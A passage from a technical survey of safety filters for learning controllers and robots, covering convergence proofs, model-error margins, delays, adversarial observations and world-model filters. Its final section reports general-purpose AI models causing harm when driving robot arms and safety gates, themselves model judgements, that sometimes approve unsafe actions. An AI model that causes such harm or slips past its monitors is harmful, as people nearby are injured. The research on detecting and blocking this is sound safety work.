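The task policy learns by Q-learning, except that the target for a rejected action is zero. Goodall and Belardinelli use this target because a partly trained filter sometimes accepts a fatal but rewarding action, and the policy can then keep proposing it. Their update requires non-negative rewards. On the platform, where each move has a reward of −1, a target of zero would make the rejected moves look best.

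There are three versions. The exact version knows all the transition probabilities, the model-based version estimates them by counting outcomes, and the model-free version learns the risks directly. The convergence proof for the two learned versions goes as follows:

1. The backup policy converges to the safest possible policy.
2. The risk estimates converge to the true risks under that policy.
3. From some point on, the filter therefore classifies every action correctly.
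4. After that point, the task policy is learning in a fixed problem, and ordinary Q-learning theory applies.

Like the proof by Thomas and colleagues, this one assumes that if an action is too risky, the risk becomes apparent within a known number of steps. It also assumes that the filter's classifications eventually stop changing. The second assumption could fail for an action whose true risk exactly equals the budget, because the estimate might keep crossing the threshold forever.

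The most demanding assumption is that the learner visits every state and action infinitely often. In the exact version, the task policy can learn about a rejected action without executing it. The learned versions need data about dangerous actions to estimate their risks, so exploration again conflicts with safety. Only the exact version guarantees safety from the start of training.

The model-based version has a separate guarantee that applies once the learner has enough data. With Goodall and Belardinelli's settings for a grid of 225 squares and five actions, the formula in their proof requires more than ten billion visits to each combination of square and action, so in practice the evidence for this version comes from experiments.

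### Optimal under which limit?

RECREG converges to the best policy under its per-step budgets, which can be much worse than the best policy with a total risk of ε. If ε is 5% and the filter divides it evenly over 100 steps, each step has a budget of 0.05%. The filter then forbids crossing a bridge with a 1% risk, although crossing it once would use only a fifth of the total. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that an even split is usually too conservative and describe a rule that carries unused risk forward.

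The bound on total risk can also fail, because it allows the starting state to have a risk of up to ε under the backup policy, but the proof adds up only the budgets. Suppose ε is again 5%, split evenly over 100 steps, and the first step has an unavoidable risk of 4%. The filter rejects every proposal there, so the backup policy acts, with a 4% risk. The task policy can still add almost 0.05% at each of the other 99 steps, which brings the total to about 8.6%. The bound holds if the starting states have no risk under the backup policy.

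### What RECREG achieved

Goodall and Belardinelli report results for all three versions in four small environments. The table gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of safe episodes at the end of training:

| Environment | Safety target | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data buffer | 96% | −21.4 (95.1%) | −22.9 (98.5%) | −21.7 (96.1%) |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (99.8%) | 1.00 (99.8%) |
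| Colour-bomb grid | 99% | 26.3 (99.7%) | 23.2 (99.6%) | 26.5 (97.9%) |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 1.00 (99.7%) | 0.06 (98.4%) | 0.91 (89.4%) |

The learned versions did well in the first two environments. In Pac-Man, which has 8,124 states, the model-based version rarely collected the food, and the model-free version collected it but was caught far too often. The exact version collected the food and avoided being caught, so the task is compatible with safety and the learned versions failed because they lacked information. The convergence theorem as stated does not cover the buffer task, because that task has negative rewards.

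They also built a version with neural networks, which the theorems do not cover, and tested it on Seaquest and Safety Gym. In Seaquest, under the rule about returning divers, the learner committed 2.5 violations per 10,000 steps with the filter and 17.9 without it. Its average score was 2,700 with the filter and 2,440 without it, a difference within the statistical error.

In Safety Gym, the filter lowered the return on all three navigation tasks. On the hardest, the violation rate fell from 18.8% to 2.1%, while the return fell from 20.6 to 7.9. On the other two, the return fell by 22% and 57%. Some of the lost reward may have been impossible to earn safely, since the unfiltered learner earned it while breaking the rules. Oh et al. found no such loss on related tasks, but their rollout filter could run the simulator itself, while this one had to predict danger from camera images with a learned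 model.

### Mixing two policies instead of overriding one

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, take a different route. Their method, RL-AR, blends the action of a safety controller with that of the learned policy:

executed a = β(s) × controller's a + (1 − β(s)) × learned a

The weight β(s) starts close to 1 in every state, so the controller mostly determines the actions at first. The method then adjusts β(s) to maximise the estimated return, which shifts control to the learned policy in states where it does better than the controller.

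Tian and colleagues prove that if the learned policy converges to a unique best policy, the blend can converge to it too, with β at zero. But this is the best policy for the reward, not the best safe policy. The method also doesn't check whether the blended action is safe. When the cart is 4.59 m from the wall and moving at 4.2 m/s, it has to brake at 1.1 m/s² or more. If the controller brakes at 2 m/s² and the learned policy accelerates at 2 m/s², the blend is safe only if β is at least about 0.78.

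In simulations of four tasks (two blood-glucose problems, a chemical reactor and a cart-pole), RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 training episodes over five runs. Plain SAC failed in 19 to 99 of them, depending on the task. After training, RL-AR's return was higher than SAC's on three tasks and about equal on the fourth. The safety controller, which plans ahead with an estimated model, also had no failures on its own, so RL-AR's early safety came from it. When two parameters of a simulated patient were far below their values in that model, the controller miscalculated the insulin dose, and in the worst cases all 100 episodes failed.

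## When the model, the sensors or the timing are wrong

Like the insulin controller, filters with safety proofs depend on a correct model. The proofs also assume that the filter receives the true current state and can act on it immediately. These assumptions hold only approximately on a physical machine, so designers usually add a safety margin, which makes the filter more conservative.

### The margin for a wrong model

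Suppose the true next state is never further than w from the predicted one, and the safety measure V changes by at most L per unit of state. Then

V(true next state) ≥ V(predicted next state) − L × w,

so a check that demands a predicted value of at least L × w keeps the true value from falling below zero.

For the braking cart, V = d − v²/4 changes by 1 per metre of d and by at most 2 per m/s of v at speeds up to 4 m/s, so L = √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. With w = 0.05, the check needs a margin of about 0.11 m.

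This margin covers only one step. If an error uses it up, V is zero, and full braking at best keeps V constant in the model, so no action passes the check at the next step. The cart needs 20 steps to stop from 4 m/s, and 20 unfavourable errors in a row could add up to more than a metre. To guarantee safety for the whole run, the designer has to compute a region in which the cart always has an action that keeps it there for every error up to w. One such region is d ≥ v²/3, which allows for weak brakes. At 4 m/s it requires 5.33 m to the wall instead of 4 m.

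### The error bound of a real drone

On real hardware, the value of w comes from measurements. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured it for their simulated and real drones by comparing each state with the model's prediction. The largest error was 0.0205 in simulation, with random starting states and random actions, and 0.1267 on the real Crazyflie. Each figure combines errors in position, speed and angle. The real drone's filter also used a simpler, linear model and steps twice as long, so the gap does not come only from the difference between simulation and reality.

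Because the real measurements contained many outliers, the researchers set their error bound at the mean plus three standard deviations, 0.0515, rather than at the largest error. The theorem behind their filter requires every error to stay within the bound, but the largest measured error was about two and a half times as big. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would exceed the bound, or about one every two flights of 375 steps. The outliers make that estimate too optimistic. Whatever the distribution, at most a tenth of the measured errors can lie that far above the mean, which would be about 37 steps per flight.

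The filter could also exceed its limits at a penalty, so the drone is guaranteed to stay within them only if the solver finds a plan that exceeds none of them and all later errors stay below 0.0515. Otherwise, the evidence for safety is how the drone behaved in tests.

### Motors that need time to respond

Some model errors are systematic. For example, a filter's model often assumes that a motor delivers the commanded force at once, but the current in the motor takes time to build up. If the cart's braking force rises to its full value with a time constant of 0.1 s, the cart needs about 0.39 m more to stop from 4 m/s.

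Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, prove that a barrier function designed for the simplified model can still protect the full machine. The fast part, such as the motor, must settle reliably and quickly enough compared with the rest. The filter must also satisfy a stricter condition than the usual one:

dh/dt ≥ −κh + η, with η > 0.

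At the edge of the region, where h = 0, the controller now has to increase h at a rate of at least η. The cart cannot do this at the edge of its largest safe region, because full braking only holds h constant there. The designer therefore has to give up part of that region to keep some braking power in reserve. Faster motors allow a larger certified region.

### Commands that arrive late

Suppose the cart is 5 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, and each command takes effect 0.2 s after it is sent. Based on its current state alone, the cart can stop with a metre to spare. But if the last two commands told it to accelerate, it will be 4.16 m from the wall and moving at 4.4 m/s before any new command takes effect, and it will then be too late to stop before the wall.

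*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) therefore applies the safety condition to the state predicted for when the new command takes effect. In the example, the cart must start braking 5.68 m from the wall. An inexact model adds to this distance because its errors accumulate over the delay.

Late measurements cause a similar problem. A robot can work out its own motion since the last measurement from the commands it has sent, but not the motion of people around it. A pedestrian who walks at 1.5 m/s may be 0.6 m away from a position recorded 0.4 s ago. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) includes the worst-case delay in the game from which it computes a shield. The shield allows an action only if it is safe whatever the opponent could have done in the meantime. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also calculates the longest tolerable delay for each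 state, and tests the shields in a driving simulator at intersections with cars and pedestrians.

A new measurement can also change the safe region. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a robot that rebuilds its region at every sensor update, and notes that a newly detected obstacle can rule out places it had regarded as safe. This breaks the induction proof, which needs the region to stay the same or grow. The proof holds again if the robot treats everything it has not observed as a possible obstacle. This limits a cart that can see only 4 m ahead to a top speed of 4 m/s.

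Filters differ in how well they tolerate bad measurements. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) tested five filters on a simulated humanoid, adding noise to the distances they received and, in separate tests, delaying the obstacle positions. With noise, a filter based on repulsive forces around obstacles soon had many more collisions, while a barrier filter stayed relatively stable. With delay, however, the repulsive-force filter had the fewest collisions. A good result with perfect sensing therefore doesn't show which filter will do best on a real robot.

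### Falsified observations

An attacker can also feed a filter a wrong state on purpose. Neural networks that estimate a position from images are vulnerable to this, because tiny changes to the pixels can shift the estimate a long way. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, assume that an attacker can change each input value by at most a known amount. At each step their filter does the following:

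1. A verification tool calculates limits on the network's output for every input the attacker could have started from.
2. The filter widens these limits by the network's ordinary error. The result is a box of states that must contain the true one.
3. The filter accepts the proposed action if it leads into the largest safe region from every state in the box, whatever the disturbance.
4. Otherwise, the filter executes the action whose worst result over the whole box is best.

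One test of GUARDIAN used a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway and estimates its position from camera images. Without a filter, an attack that falsified the images steered the aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 simulated trajectories consistent with the falsified images. In a second test, vehicles estimated their positions from their distances to four landmarks. A standard reachability filter, which treats the estimate as correct, let some vehicles leave the permitted square, while GUARDIAN kept them all inside.

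For a short stretch of the runway, part of the box of possible states lay outside the safe region. The filter then commanded a full right turn, which was the safe direction for every state in the box. The proof requires that one direction be safe for all of them. If the aircraft might be near either edge of the runway, either turn could be unsafe, and the guarantee no longer holds. The method also relies on grid-based reachability, which is practical only for systems with few state variables, and its proof covers only systems with a single control input.

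### Filters that work from camera images

GUARDIAN needs an engineer to specify which quantities make up the state, which is hard for spilling, melting or tearing. A newer type of filter uses a neural network, called a world model, to compress camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predict how actions change it. The designer labels recorded images as safe or unsafe and trains a safety critic on futures that the world model predicts. In *AnySafe* (2025), the operator of a running robot can supply an image of what it should avoid.

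Such a filter can fail if the images do not contain the information it needs. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The task policy kept the pan there, and the filter had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C:

| Images used in training | Images used by the running filter | Pan lifted |
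|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 3 of 20 trials |
| Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | 20 of 20 |
| Colour and thermal | Colour | 20 of 20 |

A simple classifier had labelled 87% of the colour images correctly, but most of those images were safe. Its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally. The third filter learned from thermal images in training that lifting the pan helps. It still couldn't measure the temperature, so it lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the second filter did.

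In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the colour-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once in 50 trials. The researchers then lowered each filter's threshold to a level expected to miss about 12% of spills. Both filters let the full bottle spill in 14% of trials. With the empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18%. The lower threshold made up for the missing sensor, but it also made the colour-only filter block most harmless pours.

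*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes what happens when a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent state. The safety filter must treat them alike, so it either blocks a safe action or allows a dangerous one.

The world model's predictions can also be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next image. It uses recent errors to build a set of plausible states, and the filter takes the lowest safety value in that set. This works like the margin L × w with a w that the robot keeps measuring. The filter becomes more cautious when predictions get worse, but only after the errors have appeared.

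### Training against an opponent

A reachability grid cannot find the worst disturbance for a robot with dozens of state variables, so several recent methods train an opponent instead. The safety controller learns to raise the safety critic's value, and the opponent learns to choose disturbances, such as pushes, that lower it.

A controller that trains against one opponent may learn to beat only that opponent. For this reason, the method in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps a leaderboard of past opponents. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) trains its final opponent against controllers saved from many training runs. Neither step ensures that the opponent finds the worst disturbance. The training method in *Turning Safety into Competence* provably converges, but only to a local solution, which a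 very different attack might still defeat.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) trained a filter in this way for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables that had to jump a 25 cm gap. In 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, an opponent pushed the robot's body with a force of up to 30 newtons. A filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot cross. One that also aimed for the far side often got it across, but the robot could fall on landing. The paper's filter requires the robot to cross and then stay safe, and it succeeded significantly more often than either of the other two.

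*LEAP-CBF* (2026) tested safety filters on a real four-legged robot that walked through four waypoints while a small drone kept turning towards it at random. All the filters had been trained with a drone that flew straight at constant speed. When the drone turned into the robot's path, the robot collided with it using a standard reachability filter but avoided it using the paper's filter. Overall, the paper's filter had the highest safety rate, followed by the reachability filter.

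### A filter for human drivers

A strong opponent can also make a task impossible. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) built a filter for people driving in a realistic racing simulator. They did not train it against a hostile rival car, because a rival that may swerve at any moment can always cause a crash, and a filter that guarded against this would forbid overtaking. Their filter therefore offers no guarantee against collisions with other cars.

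The driver takes the place of the task policy. A safety critic learned from 12.8 million simulated steps, and the filter applies a barrier condition to it:

Q(s, a) ≥ 0.7 × V(s),

where V(s) is the value of the best action. No step may use up more than 30% of the remaining margin. The filter considers 2,000 mixtures of the driver's action and the safety controller's, and executes the one closest to the driver's that meets the condition. Searching all possible actions gave unsatisfactory safety, because the learned critic was not accurate enough.

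Of the study's 83 participants, 29 drove with this filter, 25 drove with no filter, and 29 drove with a last-resort filter, which gives the safety controller full control at the edge of the safe region. Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. Its advantage over the last-resort filter was not statistically significant, and neither was the reduction in collisions.

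The new filter intervened more often than the last-resort one (30.3% of driving time compared with 19.7%) but changed the driver's input less (0.184 on average compared with 0.305). Its users felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. After the assistance ended, average lap times got longer in both filtered groups, while unassisted drivers kept improving. This difference was not significant either, but the researchers warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter. The tests also took place in ideal weather with tyre wear switched off, the same conditions in which the critic had learned.

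### Robots steered by foundation models

Large general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude can now control robot arms directly. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks with hazards such as a phone next to a bowl of water. Between 9% and 77% of runs ended in harm, which includes near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. It then added three safety gates, where a second, faster model scores the task, each action, and each release or pour, and blocks any that score low. In simulation, the gates cut the harm rate from 11.2% to zero for GPT-6 Astra and from 61.2% to 12.7% for GPT-6 Luna. On the physical arm, four models caused no harm in 13 runs each, while Grok 4.7's harm rate fell from 76.9% to 38.5%. With only 13 runs, a model that caused no harm could still have a true harm rate of up to about 20%.

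These gates can catch hazards that a check against a computed safe region would miss, but their approval is a model's judgement and can be wrong. A collision filter would let the arm drop the phone into the water, because its designer defined failure as hitting something. The gates can recognise this hazard from the camera image. More than 99.9% of the actions they approved for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were safe, but weaker models proposed more unsafe actions, and the gates approved some of them. The gates also don't guarantee that a safe next action exists, whereas every state in a computed safe region has one. After a rejection, the model that proposed the action has to find a better one.

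*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) combines the two kinds of check. A barrier filter keeps a robot arm away from obstacles, but the arm has to touch the object it must pick up. The filter therefore uses the control model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image influence its output, to identify the target and remove it from the list of obstacles. If the attention is on the wrong object, the filter no longer keeps the arm away from that object, even if the barrier function is exact.
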